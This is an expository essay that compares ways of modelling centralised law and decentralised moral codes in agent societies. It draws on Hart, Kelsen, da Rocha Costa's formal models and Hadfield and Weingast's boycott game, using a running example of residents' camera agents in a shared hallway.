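# Centralised law and decentralised morality: modelling conflicting moral codes in a society of agents

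## What legal and moral norms are, and what "centralised" means

An agent society is a lasting, organised group of agents (people or computer programs) that members can join and leave. Such a society usually has one body of law, which parliaments, courts and similar institutions make, change and interpret. It also has many moral codes, which its members hold, argue over and enforce on one another. Law and morality overlap a good deal, since both forbid theft and violence, but they can also require opposite things of the same agent at the same time.

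Philosophers of law have long studied how law and morality relate. Computer scientists came to the question through multi-agent systems, in which programs with separate owners and aims interact and nobody controls what goes on inside each program. Writers in both fields disagree about how to model law and morality together. Some keep them as separate structures, some treat law as a set of shared rulings that individuals enforce, and others put all norms into one ranking. They also disagree about whether a society should merge its moral codes or leave them to differ.

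A small case helps to compare these views. In a block of flats, each resident has a software agent that operates a camera in the shared hallway. The law permits recording. Some residents belong to group A, whose moral code forbids recording people without their consent. Others belong to group B, whose code requires residents to record, for safety. In a second version, the law forbids recording and everything else stays the same.

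### Agents, norms and sanctions

An agent is a person or a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. *Regulated MAS* (multi-agent systems), by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, describes the kind of agents for which norms are worth having. These agents decide for themselves, may be malicious or incompetent, come and go, and serve different principals (the people or firms for whom they act) whose goals may clash. The residents' camera agents fit this description. Where a program only represents a person, Noriega and colleagues hold that the rules apply to the person, who answers for any breach, much as a business owner remains answerable for a government filing that an accountant prepared. On that view, a neighbour who objects to a recording has a complaint against the resident, not the software.

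A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits a kind of conduct and that an agent can break. Using constraints that no one can break is called regimentation. If a building manager fits every camera in the hallway with a locked shutter, A's norm is no longer needed there. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a fence whose door opens only to a valid ticket, which keeps people without tickets off the platform. Regimentation can prevent an act in this way, but it cannot make an autonomous agent perform an act that it has decided against. The manager could install an always-on camera, but then the manager would be recording, and the residents would still not have done what B's code requires.

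Most norms also have conditions. Andrighetto and colleagues cite a schema by Tuomela and Bonnevier-Tuomela in which an individual of a certain kind, in a certain group, ought to perform a task in a given situation. B's norm, that a resident of the building ought to record when someone is in the hallway, fits this schema. A's norm also has a condition, the absence of consent, which becomes important later.

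A sanction is a penalty for breaking a norm. When ordinary members impose it, by blame, refusal to deal or exclusion, it is a peer sanction. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) argued that obligation cannot be defined by its sanctions. On his account, "you must not record" does not mean "you will probably suffer if you do". A man who has bribed the police and the court still has a duty to report for military service, although he runs no risk of punishment. For people who accept a rule, a breach is also a reason for the penalty as well as a sign that one may follow. Hart called theirs the internal point of view. Someone who takes the external point of view attends to a group's rules only to predict trouble. A camera agent that only computes the expected fine models the law from the external point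 of view and has no representation of why anyone would deserve the fine.

A legal system consists of the norms that recognised institutions identify, change and interpret by known procedures. A moral code is the set of moral norms that one agent or group holds, which hardly anyone else may share. A society's moral system includes all the moral codes held within it, together with the judgments and sanctions by which members apply them.

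### Five functions that a society can centralise

Hart explained what law adds to custom by imagining a society with no legislature, courts or officials. Its members have only what he called primary rules, which require or forbid actions, and only the group's general attitude upholds these rules. He thought that a small community with close ties of kinship and belief could live like this in a stable environment. Any other society living this way would have three defects. No text or official could settle doubts about what the rules were. The rules would grow and decay slowly, and nobody could change them deliberately. Disputes over whether someone had broken a rule would drag on because nobody had the authority to end them.

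The remedy for each defect is a secondary rule, meaning a rule about the primary rules. A rule of recognition specifies how people can identify the group's rules. Rules of change empower a person or body to introduce new rules and remove old ones. Rules of adjudication empower someone to decide with authority whether someone has broken a rule. Most legal systems also reserve all or most punishment for officials.

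This account yields five functions: making, identifying, changing, interpreting and enforcing norms. A function is centralised when one recognised body performs it for everyone. Hart grouped making and changing under rules of change, but they are separate here because a legal norm can begin in long customary practice, without a central body making it. Such a norm is still legal because the rule of recognition includes custom among the sources of law.

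| Function | Law, typically | Morality, typically |
|---|---|---|
| Making | A legislature enacts norms; some systems also accept custom and court decisions as sources | Norms grow out of practice, upbringing and personal values |
| Identifying | Officials apply a shared test, such as enactment by the right body | Each agent or group knows its own code; no shared test exists |
| Changing | A body amends or repeals a norm from a set date | Norms gain and lose acceptance slowly; nobody can repeal one |
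| Interpreting | Courts give authoritative rulings | Members judge for themselves, and disputes can stay open |
| Enforcing | Officials apply penalties that the law specifies or limits | Members blame, shun or exclude; conscience does part of the work |

Both columns need the word "typically". In the legal column, central enforcement is the least certain entry. Hart took the history of law as evidence that many societies had official rulings on who had broken a rule long before they had official punishment, and some theorists argue that law doesn't need central enforcement at all. Enforcement also varies in online trade. Noriega and colleagues contrast eBay, where the marketplace both issues and enforces the rules, with the old Usenet discussion boards, where buyers and sellers found each other directly and had no ready means of enforcing anything.

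Moral codes can have institutions too. Andrighetto and colleagues borrow the example of a priest whose church authorities forbid him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless both promise to bring up the children in the faith. If he marries them without the promise, he may face a reprimand, but the couple are still married under the church's own rules. He lacked permission to marry them but had the power to, in the sense that his act counts as a marriage. Legislating and judging are powers of this sort. A vote counts as making law if it is held in parliament, but not if it is held in a café. A church may centralise such powers for its own members but not for everyone, so the moral system of the wider society stays decentralised even if some of the codes in it have central authorities.

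In the hallway example, a newcomer's agent can look up the statute on recording and find out when it took effect. If a case arises, a court can rule on whether the statute covers sound as well as pictures. But if the newcomer wonders whether a nod to the camera counts as consent under A's moral code, the members of A can offer only their opinions, which may differ.

### What makes a legal system one system

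Of the five functions, identifying norms does most to turn separate rules into a system. In its simplest form, Hart's rule of recognition refers to a list of rules, perhaps carved on a public monument. After the rules are written down, the decisive step is for people to treat the text as the proper way to settle doubts about what the rules are. Modern legal systems instead identify rules by general features, such as enactment by a specified body, long customary practice or a relation to past judicial decisions. They rank these features, so a statute commonly prevails over custom and precedent. A system with courts has a rudimentary rule of recognition even if nobody has stated one, because when a court has the last word on whether someone broke a rule, its judgments unavoidably become a guide to what the rules are.

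The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen (1881–1973) explained the unity of law differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* describes his theory that an act creates law only if a higher legal norm authorises it. A Californian statute is valid because the state constitution empowers the legislature to pass it, and the state constitution is valid because the US constitution allows for it. No higher legal norm authorises the US constitution. The fact that people once adopted it cannot make it binding either, because, as David Hume argued, no "ought" follows from premises that only describe what is the case. Anyone who treats the system as binding must therefore presuppose that its first constitution is valid. The content of that presupposition is the basic norm.

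Kelsen also claimed that all the norms of a legal system derive their validity from one basic norm, and that any two norms that derive from the same basic norm belong to the same system. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz disputed both claims. In an orderly secession, the old state legally authorises the new one, so two separate legal systems derive their validity from the same basic norm. Raz also saw no need for all the valid norms of one system to share a single origin.

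Hart's rule exists in what officials and others actually do, while Kelsen's is an assumption, but the two accounts are closer than this difference suggests. Kelsen granted that a legal order is valid only if the population by and large follows it, and that a successful revolution brings in a new basic norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that social practice determines the content of the basic norm, which is close to Hart's position. Hart's version seems more convenient for modelling an agent society, because a designer can specify which texts and rulings the agents treat as authoritative and can observe whether they do.

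Kelsen's version is still useful in one respect. He noted that an anarchist who teaches law can describe what the law requires without approving of any of it, by arguing as if she accepted the basic norm. Raz called such claims detached statements, and gave the further example of a Catholic priest who is an expert on Jewish law. Camera agents need the same skill, because a resident in group B may well want an agent that can work out what group A's code requires, if only to predict how the neighbours will react, without adopting that code.

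Morality has no agreed counterpart to either device. Hart gave the main reason in a later chapter, *Justice and Morality*. It makes sense to announce that an act will be a crime from 1 January, but it is paradoxical, if not nonsensical, to announce that an act will stop being immoral tomorrow because somebody has so decided. Hart took this to be part of what "morality" means, so he did not think a society could one day acquire a moral legislature. Laws can still influence morals. A statute may slowly raise the general standard of honesty, or it may forbid a practice that people think obligatory and fail to change their minds. But nobody can be sure of such effects in advance, whereas a clear and valid repeal certainly changes the law.

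Kelsen reached a similar conclusion from his relativism. He held that every normative outlook rests on its own basic norm, which people may accept or reject. Groups A and B could then each have their own basic norm, with no higher norm above them. Gert (1998), in *Morality*, saw morality as less fragmented. He described it as an informal system that always sets a range of acceptable options but doesn't give a unique answer to every moral question, and a court could hardly work with such a system.

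These points leave open whether one moral code is the true one. Many philosophers reject Kelsen's idea that moral reasons apply only to those who opt in, and Hart meant his description to be neutral between rival theories of what morality is. Morality lacks an agreed public test, and A and B would still have no such test even if one of them were right. Hart expected the morality of any lasting society to restrict violence and require some honesty, so the two groups may agree on nearly everything except cameras.

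### Legal, social and moral norms

Some residents may keep their cameras off because everyone else on the floor does, which is neither a legal reason nor, strictly, a moral one. In *Social rules for agent systems*, Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020) treat such social norms as a separate type from legal and moral norms, and compare the types on several points.

An institutional authority enforces legal norms through direct harms such as fines, while society enforces social and moral norms itself, mostly by lowering the offender's standing. Moral norms differ from social ones in whose values they express. A legal norm expresses what the authority thinks best, a social norm reflects what happens in the community, and a moral norm belongs to an agent's own values. Mellema and colleagues imagine a society that regards wearing a bicycle helmet as morally good, because careful riders spare others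 trouble, and a Dutch person living there who considers a helmet needless caution. A social norm, unlike a moral one, also depends on the belief that others follow it. A resident who keeps the camera off to fit in will turn it on once the neighbours turn theirs on, but a convinced member of A will leave it off even then.

In a software model of such a society, one central system can detect breaches of legal norms and hand out penalties. Mellema and colleagues consider this the easier design, but it suits moral and social norms badly, because those require each agent to have its own means of noticing what others do and reacting to it. A mixed design lets agents sanction one another and adds a few agents whose only job is to enforce the law.

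Norms also change from one type to another. A moral or social norm becomes law when an authority decides that it matters enough to need official enforcement, and it usually becomes more abstract in the process to cover more situations. A social norm becomes moral when people come to see the conduct as good in itself. Mellema and colleagues give the example of the former Dutch norm that women stay at home with the children, which began as the usual arrangement and came to be seen as the right one. In the opposite direction, people can keep following a legal norm after it is repealed. When the Netherlands raised the limit on some motorways from 120 to 130 kilometres an hour, many drivers at first kept to 120. Mellema and colleagues think that moral norms rarely become social norms.

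These claims rest on conceptual argument and everyday examples, without data or simulation, and the motorway example is weaker than it looks. Drivers who stay at 120 may be upholding a norm, but they may equally be following a habit or saving fuel. Mellema and colleagues remark that an onlooker cannot observe the motive of people who drive slowly for the sake of the environment. If the drivers at 120 had condemned those at 130, that would be stronger evidence that a norm had persisted despite the law.

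On this account, the first version of the hallway case could become the second if the legislature turned A's norm into a general ban. The norm would then exist in both the statute and A's code, and a later repeal would remove only the statute. In *Law and Morality*, Gardner describes a quicker process, in which a morally justified legal norm becomes part of morality because it is justified. He is concerned with what morality really requires, whereas Mellema and colleagues are concerned with the norms that agents happen to hold. A justified ban on recording sound could therefore belong to morality in Gardner's sense but appear in neither group's code.

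### Clashes of goals, norms and judgments

Two goals are incompatible when agents cannot achieve both. For example, one resident wants a complete record of everyone who enters the building, and a neighbour wants to come home without being recorded. Neither goal depends on a norm, and the two may be able to bargain, perhaps by agreeing on hours when the cameras are off.

Two norms conflict when an agent cannot obey both. Suppose that a resident belongs to both groups, and a visitor who has not consented to being recorded walks in. A's code forbids the recording and B's code requires it. If the visitor had consented, A's norm would not apply and there would be no conflict. The first version of the law permits recording but does not require it, so the resident can follow either code without breaking the law. The second version bans recording even with the visitor's consent, so it conflicts with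 B's code whether or not the visitor consents. Members of A can obey both the law and their own code by not recording.

A moral contradiction arises when two parties pass opposite moral judgments on the same act because their norms conflict. It can occur even if no single agent faces a dilemma. If each resident belongs to only one group, everyone can follow their own code without inner conflict. But people also judge others by norms that those others do not hold, as Mellema and colleagues observe. When a member of B records a visitor without consent, A's members therefore blame the act, while B's members praise it. If the two sides disagreed only about whether the visitor had consented, this would be a factual dispute rather than a moral contradiction, and the footage might settle it.

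A remedy for one kind of clash may not work for another. If a rule ranks one norm above the other, the resident who belongs to two groups can use it to decide what to do. The same rule cannot reconcile the neighbours, because they already knew what their own codes required. Similarly, a court can close the legal case by finding the recording lawful, but A's members can still blame the resident.

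## The view that law and morality need two different models

If a court finds the hallway recording lawful and A's members still blame the resident, neither side has misapplied its own norms. A model that stores every norm in one place cannot easily represent this. It would contain both A's prohibition and B's obligation, which would imply that the resident deserves both blame and praise for the same recording. One solution is to give the society a single legal structure and each agent or group its own moral structure.

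Several writers on artificial agents separate law from morality along these lines. Mellema and colleagues tie moral norms to an agent's own values and legal norms to an authority. *Ethics and autonomous agents*, a report from the ETHICAA project, distinguishes morals from law by their lack of explicit penalties. In *Situated legal systems and their operational semantics* (2015), the computer scientist Antônio Carlos da Rocha Costa fully defined the legal structure in formal terms, and a year later he sketched an accompanying moral structure.

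### One legal system for everyone

The legal model adopts Kelsen's idea of a legal system but does not model the content of the laws or the officials' reasoning. It has three parts that change over time. The legal order is the set of norms valid at a given time. The legal organs are the agents the system authorises to perform legal acts, such as passing laws, judging and fining. The record of legal facts lists these authorisations and whatever the organs have officially established about people's conduct. Any member of the society can normally consult the legal order, but only the organs can consult the record.

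Legal norms in this model do not address the residents directly. Following Kelsen, da Rocha Costa writes a norm as a link between a conduct and an authorisation to punish it:

$$(Ag_1, Ct_1) \Downarrow Auth(Ag_2, Ct_2)$$

A legal norm has the form "if an agent of type $Ag_1$ engages in conduct of type $Ct_1$, an organ of type $Ag_2$ ought to have the authority to respond with a sanction of type $Ct_2$". In the second version of the hallway case, the ban on recording links "a resident records" to "an inspector may impose a fine". A legal duty to record would have the same form, with "a resident fails to record" as the condition.

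The notation distinguishes a fine from a tax. Hart doubted that Kelsen's framework could do this, since both take money from someone who has done something. A fine for recording punishes the recording. If the city instead charged an annual fee for hallway cameras, the norm would punish only failure to pay, and owning a camera would remain lawful.

The notation also distinguishes two meanings of "the law permits recording". The permission is weak if no norm deals with the conduct, and strong if the legislature once banned the conduct for a large class of agents and then narrowed the ban to exempt some of them. For example, if recording in shared buildings was illegal for everyone until the legislature exempted residents, the residents have a strong permission. The first version of the hallway case is consistent with either kind of permission.

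A norm enters the legal order only when an authorised organ creates it, and it leaves only through an authorised act of derogation, or repeal. Each organ's authorisation comes from an earlier legal act, so the chain needs a starting point. This is a founder agent, whose first act the model assumes is authorised, and this assumption is how the model expresses Kelsen's basic norm. These definitions give Da Rocha Costa a short proof by induction that the legal order never contains an invalid norm. The founder's norms are valid by assumption, and every later step either removes a norm or adds one that an authorised organ created.

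Punishment takes several decisions. Suppose that Ben, a member of group B, records a visitor while the ban is in force. One organ must accept as a legal fact that he did so, a judge must authorise an inspector to fine him, and the inspector must collect the fine. The norm makes each of these acts lawful but does not cause any of them, so any official may decline to act. The paper's worked example is a set of Brazilian rules on fishing during the spawning season, which let native fishers catch up to three kilograms a day to feed themselves. When an inspector registers that a fisher has exceeded the limit, a second rule lets an organ create an authorisation to charge the fine. Da Rocha Costa derives this authorisation on paper and reports no data on how fishers or inspectors behave.

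He also argues that a legal system always yields a definite outcome. If a norm covers the case, a sanction ought to follow. If none does, an organ may have the power to make a new norm for the case, and if no organ has that power, the case fails. Officials may argue about which of these applies, but the competent organ's decision settles the matter. A's members have no comparable way to settle whether a nod to the camera counts as consent.

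The model covers only enacted law. It leaves out how custom creates or erodes legal norms, and Kelsen's condition that a norm must be at least minimally effective to stay valid. Modelling either would require tracking how people behave over long periods.

### A moral model for each agent or group

In 2016 da Rocha Costa, in *Moral Systems of Agent Societies*, proposed the moral counterpart. Like Kelsen on law, he described the structure of moral systems and left their content open. His basic unit is the moral model, which has five parts:

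- The agents and groups to which the model refers. Whoever holds the model chooses them freely, so A's model might include visitors while B's includes only residents.
- Moral norms, which prohibit, oblige or permit a class of agents to perform a class of conducts.
- Judgment rules, which say when someone may praise or blame an agent for a conduct.
- Moral facts, which record that a certain agent performs a certain conduct at a certain time, whether past, present or future.
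- Moral judgments, which record that a certain agent, at a certain time, assigned praise or blame to a moral fact.

The judgment rules connect norms to judgments. Write $prf^{t}(j, c)$ for the fact that agent $j$ performs conduct $c$ at time $t$, and $asg^{t'}(i, f, v)$ for agent $i$'s assigning the value $v$ to the fact $f$ at time $t'$. The rule for praise is then:

$$\text{if } c \text{ complies with norm } n \text{ and } prf^{t}(j,c), \text{ then } allowed\,[\,asg^{t'}(i,\, prf^{t}(j,c),\, praise)\,]$$

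The rule for blame is the same except that $c$ does not comply with $n$. Both rules allow a judgment without requiring one, much as a legal norm authorises a fine without forcing anyone to impose it. But any agent $i$ whose moral model already contains the rule may apply it, whereas in the legal model only an organ with a recorded authorisation can impose a sanction.

Judging is something agents do, so da Rocha Costa counts every moral judgment as a moral fact, which makes the set of judgments a subset of the set of facts. If Ana, a member of A, blames Ben for recording, others can judge her for blaming him. B's members may blame Ana because they think it wrong to blame people for protecting the building. To do this they need a norm about blaming, because their norm about recording does not cover it. The same device covers common moral complaints about hypocrisy, excessive harshness and undeserved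 praise.

The paper uses the term "moral model" in two ways that need to be separated. At first it means what one agent knows about another's morality, with the norms that the first agent believes the second has adopted at its core. But the rule for judging requires the judge's own moral model to contain the judgment rule. If these were the same model, a member of B who learned how A judges people would be allowed to judge by A's rules. A camera agent therefore needs one model of its own group's code, which it uses to judge, and another of the neighbours' code, which it uses only to predict.

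### Why each agent has its own truth assignment

To define what agents know, da Rocha Costa adapts a method that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses developed for networks of computers. An outside observer lists every state the society could be in and determines which propositions are true in each. An agent with limited information cannot tell some of these states apart. The agent knows a proposition if it is true in every state the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. If a pillar blocks Ana's view of a visitor who has agreed to be filmed, she cannot distinguish the actual state from one in which he refused, so she does not know that he consented.

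This handles ignorance, but it doesn't let Ana and Ben differ over whether recording is wrong, because O gives each proposition only one truth value in each state. Da Rocha Costa therefore gives each agent its own truth assignment, which marks every proposition as true or false in every state. The agents still share O's list of states, so they are talking about the same possible situations. "Residents must not record without consent" is true in Ana's assignment and false in Ben's. The model stays consistent because the sentence has a truth value only relative to a particular agent.

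An agent can also externalise itself, which in the paper means that it takes the position of O and claims that what is true in its own assignment is objectively true of the society. One agent can do this unopposed, but if two agents with opposite assignments both do it, they make incompatible claims, and each concludes that the other is objectively wrong. From O's standpoint, at least one of them has failed to assess the matter objectively.

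### Deriving the contradiction in the hallway

Take the first version of the case, in which the law permits recording. At nine o'clock Ben records a visitor without asking. Carl, like Ben, belongs to B. Before anyone has judged the recording, the two groups' moral models look like this:

| Part of the model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | All residents | All residents |
| Moral norm | Residents are prohibited from recording people without consent | Residents are obliged to record people in the hallway |
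| Judgment rules | Praise or blame according to A's norm | Praise or blame according to B's norm |
| Moral facts | Ben recorded the visitor without consent at nine | Ben recorded the visitor without consent at nine |
| Moral judgments | None yet | None yet |

The contradiction then arises in five steps.

1. Both groups accept the same moral fact. Nobody disputes that Ben made the recording or that the visitor had not consented.
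2. Ben's conduct falls in the class that A's norm prohibits, so it does not comply with A's norm. It also falls in the class that B's norm requires, so it complies with B's norm.
3. A's judgment rule now allows Ana to blame Ben, and B's rule allows Carl to praise him.
4. At ten o'clock both of them do so. Ana's model gains the judgment $asg^{10}(\text{Ana}, f, blame)$ and Carl's gains $asg^{10}(\text{Carl}, f, praise)$, where $f$ is the fact that both accept. These judgments conflict, and they rest on norms of which one obliges what the other forbids, so together they are a moral contradiction.
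5. Ana and Carl each take the standpoint of the outside observer. Ana claims that the prohibition holds for everyone in the building, and Carl claims that no such prohibition holds. The contradiction is now objective in the paper's sense.

If the two groups had kept their views to themselves, the derivation would have stopped after the third step. They would have had conflicting norms but no moral contradiction, because the definition requires actual judgments. The fifth step also depends on what the parties do. If Ana says only that people in her group consider the recording wrong, Carl can agree with her and still praise Ben.

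An agent society that runs in isolation can develop its own moral system undisturbed, but da Rocha Costa points out that agents serving several human groups must expect those humans to present their views as objective. Even if the camera agents were programmed never to claim objectivity, they would still have to deal with residents who do.

His definition of a moral conflict is also wider than two norms that cannot both be obeyed, since it includes any pair in which one norm permits an act and the other forbids it. If a third group merely permitted recording, its code would conflict with A's under this definition, even though a resident could obey both by leaving the camera off. The wider definition helps predict quarrels, because people who think an act is permissible will often defend those who do it.

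In the second version of the case, the legislature adds one norm to the legal order, and nothing in the table changes. Ana may still blame Ben and Carl may still praise him, but an inspector may now also fine him. The strongest reason for having two separate structures is that they represent this easily. A modeller can change the law while holding the moral codes fixed, or the reverse, and see what follows from each.

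### Judging a resident by the group

Agents learn about each other's morality bit by bit, from what they happen to observe, so a moral model of one agent is always incomplete. It also fits any other agent who would look the same on the available evidence. Da Rocha Costa concludes that every moral judgment concerns a class of agents and is to that extent a prejudice about the individual. Agents still need these models, because a group cannot exist without some mutual moral understanding. But the models also cause misunderstandings, and agents can easily extend a judgment about one agent to everyone who seems to belong to the same class.

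Taken literally, this makes all moral judgments prejudiced, which seems too broad. When Ana blames Ben for the recording at nine o'clock, she may know little about his character, but she is judging something he did. The paper's later, formal account is narrower and more useful. It adds a list of group identities to the moral model, each pairing a group with the conducts that the modeller considers typical of its members. A judge is then prejudiced when they judge an individual by what the group supposedly does instead of what the individual did.

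Suppose Ana believes that B's members typically film people without asking. Carl, unlike Ben, asks every visitor and records only those who agree, so his recordings do not fall under A's prohibition. If Ana blames him anyway, because "that is what B's people do with their cameras", she is judging him by the group's conduct instead of his own. Her complaints against Carl and Ben may sound the same, but they have different remedies. More information about the recording will not resolve her disagreement with Ben, because their norms conflict. She could withdraw her blame of Carl without changing her moral code, because he has not violated her norm. A designer could make camera agents less prone to this error by requiring them to support every judgment with an act of the individual, a time and some evidence.

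### What the moral model leaves out

Step two of the derivation relied on a judgment about compliance, which da Rocha Costa says in a note that he doesn't formally define. The meaning is clear enough in the hallway case, but less clear in others. Suppose a resident waters the plants by the lift. Watering plants is not recording, so on one reading it fails to comply with B's norm, and B's judgment rule allows blame. If compliance instead means not breaking the norm, watering the plants complies with A's prohibition, and A's members may praise the resident for respecting people's privacy. A workable definition needs a third result, that the norm doesn't apply, from which neither praise nor blame follows.

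A related difficulty is that the moral model has no explicit way to treat a failure to act as a conduct, yet B's members will mostly want to blame residents who fail to record. The legal model has an operation that turns any conduct into its omission, and the moral model could include the same operation.

The model also lacks an account of how moral codes change. When an agent passes a judgment, its moral model gains the judged agent, the fact and the judgment, if they were not there already. No operation adds or removes a moral norm, although the legal model has an operation for each. If half of B's members came to think that consent mattered, the modeller would have to rewrite their norms by hand. Copying the legal operations would be wrong, since nobody can repeal a moral norm from a set date. The moral model lacks a gradual process by which experience, argument or the example of others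 changes what an agent accepts.

The account of sanctions does not cover how blame affects the person blamed. Ana's judgment enters her own moral model, but nothing informs Ben of it or changes how anyone treats him. In the formal model, all of group A could blame him without his noticing. *Moral Diversity and Moral Responsibility* addresses this problem. It grants that praise and blame are often cheap talk, meaning statements that carry little weight because people lose nothing by making them. Where people's moralities differ, however, it argues that praise and blame act as costly signals, which others have reason to believe. Someone who blames a neighbour for breaking a code the neighbour rejects plausibly risks retaliation or a loss of contact. If so, the other residents can infer from Ana's blame that she takes consent seriously, whether or not it affects Ben.

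Models of reputation give moral judgment an effect in another way. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) describes a moral system as a pair of rules, one for how to act and one for how to judge, and works out the reputations that result. It identifies the systems that are "self-approving", which roughly means that people who act as the system prescribes also earn its approval, ignoring mistakes in carrying out the prescribed act. Da Rocha Costa does not connect the rules for acting with those for judging, so a group could require recording and also blame people for it. However, the 2026 paper works out reputations for a population that follows a single pair of rules, so its model would have to be extended to cover a building with two rival codes.

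The 2016 paper ends by saying that moral models should be connected with legal ones, but does not explain how. Da Rocha Costa's two models can be connected in two places. Legal acts are conducts, so they can appear as moral facts. If an inspector fines Ben under the ban, A's members may praise the inspector while B's members blame him. Morality can also influence law, because da Rocha Costa allows officials using their discretion to rely on values that the legal order does not mention. A judge who belongs to B might decline to authorise the fine, and her moral model would help explain why. Neither connection requires merging the two structures, but a modeller would still have to specify how an agent weighs a legal penalty against its neighbours' blame.

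*Interactional Moral Systems* (2019), by Costa and Helder Coelho, addresses some of this by modelling social mechanisms for the moral regulation of exchanges. It draws on a theory by the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which a party that does something for another gains a credit it may later call in. Piaget distinguished the morality of parties who respect each other as equals from that of a subordinate who respects a superior. On this approach, an exchange is stable only if the parties agree on which of these two relations they are in. If they disagree, they will eventually end the exchange or change the morality that governs it.

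This partly fills the gaps about sanctions and change. In a continuing exchange, an agent who treats others badly can lose a partner or a favour owed, and the parties can press each other to change their terms. If Ana waters Ben's plants when he travels, she can stop until he respects her wish not to be filmed. But the visitor Ben recorded has exchanged nothing with him and may never return, so the visitor has no credit to withhold. Regulating an exchange between two parties also does not explain how an entire group abandons a norm, or how its moral code relates to a statute.

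### Whether the model presupposes relativism

A philosopher may object that the moral model ought to leave open whether one side in a moral disagreement is right. If moral propositions are true only according to Ana or according to Ben, then apparently neither of them can be right. The objection has some basis in the paper, which calls moral knowledge relativistic and describes its aim as formalising moral relativity.

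The natural reply is that the model describes what agents accept, not what is right. "True in Ana's assignment" can just mean that Ana accepts the proposition. A camera agent that reports the codes of A and B in this way makes what Raz called detached statements, which commit it to neither code. Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, also need a way to represent people who reject those claims.

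The paper's formal structure supports this reply better than its vocabulary does. The structure keeps the outside observer O, who also has a truth assignment. A realist can treat O's assignment as the moral truth and say that Ana or Ben is wrong. A relativist can stress, as da Rocha Costa does, that even O's complete description depends on O's point of view, or can limit O's assignment to physical events. The word "knowledge" is harder to defend because, in ordinary use, nobody can know something false. It would be clearer to say that Ana and Ben accept or believe their norms.

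A more practical problem remains even if one accepts the reply. Each agent's truth assignment covers every proposition, including matters of fact. It could be true under Ana's assignment that the visitor refused to be filmed, and true under Ben's that he agreed. The formalism would treat this like their disagreement about whether consent matters. A designer has good reason to separate the two, because camera footage can settle the factual dispute but not the moral one. One solution is to use O's assignment for physical events and the agents' own assignments only for moral propositions. Uncertainty about the visitor's consent would then appear as an inability to distinguish two states, as it does in Halpern and Moses's method. An agent that was confidently mistaken about the facts would still need a separate record of its beliefs, which the camera agents could compare with the footage before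 anyone blamed Ben.

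## The view that law is central in its rulings but enforced by individuals

Da Rocha Costa writes every legal norm as an authorisation for some organ to punish. In *What is Law?* (2011), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue instead that law needs one public source of rulings on which acts are wrong, but that ordinary people can do all the punishing. A society must then identify, interpret and deliberately change its norms centrally. On this view, law and morality may rely on the same peer sanctions, but they differ in who decides what counts as wrong.

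Suppose the building's residents recognise a mediator who publishes rulings on disputes but cannot fine anyone. She rules that recording visitors without their consent is wrong, and the residents stop doing business with anyone who does it. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, the building now has a legal order. If the residents had shunned offenders only because they all happened to dislike being filmed, this would be a social norm.

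### Legal order as a pattern of conduct

Hadfield and Weingast define a legal order as one in which an identifiable institution deliberately classifies acts as wrongful or not wrongful, and people avoid the wrongful acts to a significant extent because of that classification. The first condition excludes custom, where the classification grows out of practice, and follows Hart's distinction between societies with and without secondary rules. The second condition excludes statutes that everyone ignores.

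The rulings come from a classification institution, which may be a supreme court, a merchants' guild, the elders of a village or a religious authority. It needs no power to punish. Hadfield and Weingast treat the two conditions as a minimum, since a tyrant's commands could meet both. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) also requires the institution to have certain "legal attributes", such as publicity and stability, which they derive from a game.

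### One boycott fails and two succeed

In the game, two buyers deal separately with one seller over repeated periods. The same structure fits other cases where several people want to restrain one, such as citizens facing a sovereign. It also fits the hallway if Ben sells a service. Suppose his camera agent watches for parcels for two neighbours, Ana and Dora, and has promised to ask visitors for consent before recording them. Each neighbour pays him 10 credits in advance every week, and doing the job properly costs him 6 credits per customer. Occasionally he gets a chance to cheat one of them, which saves him the 6 credits.

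Each week proceeds as follows:

1. Ana and Dora separately decide whether to pay Ben.
2. Ben learns whether he has a chance to cut corners, and acts.
3. Everyone sees what he did.
4. If a customer thinks he wronged her, she complains, and the mediator announces whether the act was wrongful.
5. If it was, Ana and Dora each decide, without making a pact, whether to boycott Ben for the next week.

Ana and Dora each have a private standard for what counts as a wrong against them, which Hadfield and Weingast call an idiosyncratic logic. Ana may think a nod to the camera is not consent, while Dora may care mostly about how soon she hears of a delivery. These standards can change, as when a firm reorganises its warehouse and begins to care about packaging. Neither Ben nor the other customer can work out a customer's standard with reasonable effort. Private standards are an important departure from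 most earlier models of reputation, which assumed that everybody agrees on what cheating is.

Now suppose that a credit next week is worth 0.9 credits to Ben today. If he cheats Ana this week and deals honestly with any remaining customers next week, his profits over the two weeks are:

| What happens | This week | Next week, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben serves both customers honestly | 8 | 7.2 | 15.2 |
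| Ben cheats Ana, and only Ana boycotts | 14 | 3.6 | 17.6 |
| Ben cheats Ana, and both boycott | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Cheating gains him 6 credits now, and each boycotter costs him 3.6. One boycotter therefore fails to deter him and two succeed. With a price $P$, a cost of honest performance $c$ and a discount factor $\delta$, this holds whenever

$$\frac{\delta P}{1+\delta} < c < \frac{2\delta P}{1+2\delta}$$

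With these numbers, $c$, Ben's cost of honest work, must lie between about 4.74 and 6.43. If it were lower, Ana could deter him alone, and if it were higher, even a joint one-week boycott would fail. Hadfield and Weingast assume that the cost falls within this range, so the need for joint punishment is a premise of their model, though a plausible one for many kinds of wrong.

Without the mediator, Ana and Dora cannot make the joint threat work. Dora doesn't know whether Ben has wronged Ana by Ana's own standard. Ana could announce that he had, but Ben could not have predicted her announcement when he chose how to act, so it would not have guided his choice. The mediator's rulings replace two private standards with one that all three can consult.

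### Why Dora would punish a wrong done to Ana

A shared ruling lets Dora know when a boycott is due, but she still loses something by taking part. Suppose each customer values proper service at 20 credits and a wrongful performance at nothing. Suppose also that Ben, if undeterred, would wrong each customer in a quarter of all weeks. Dora then expects $0.75 \times 20 - 10 = 5$ credits a week from dealing with him, even if he cheats at every chance. A week's boycott costs her those 5 credits, and in the model she has no concern for Ana.

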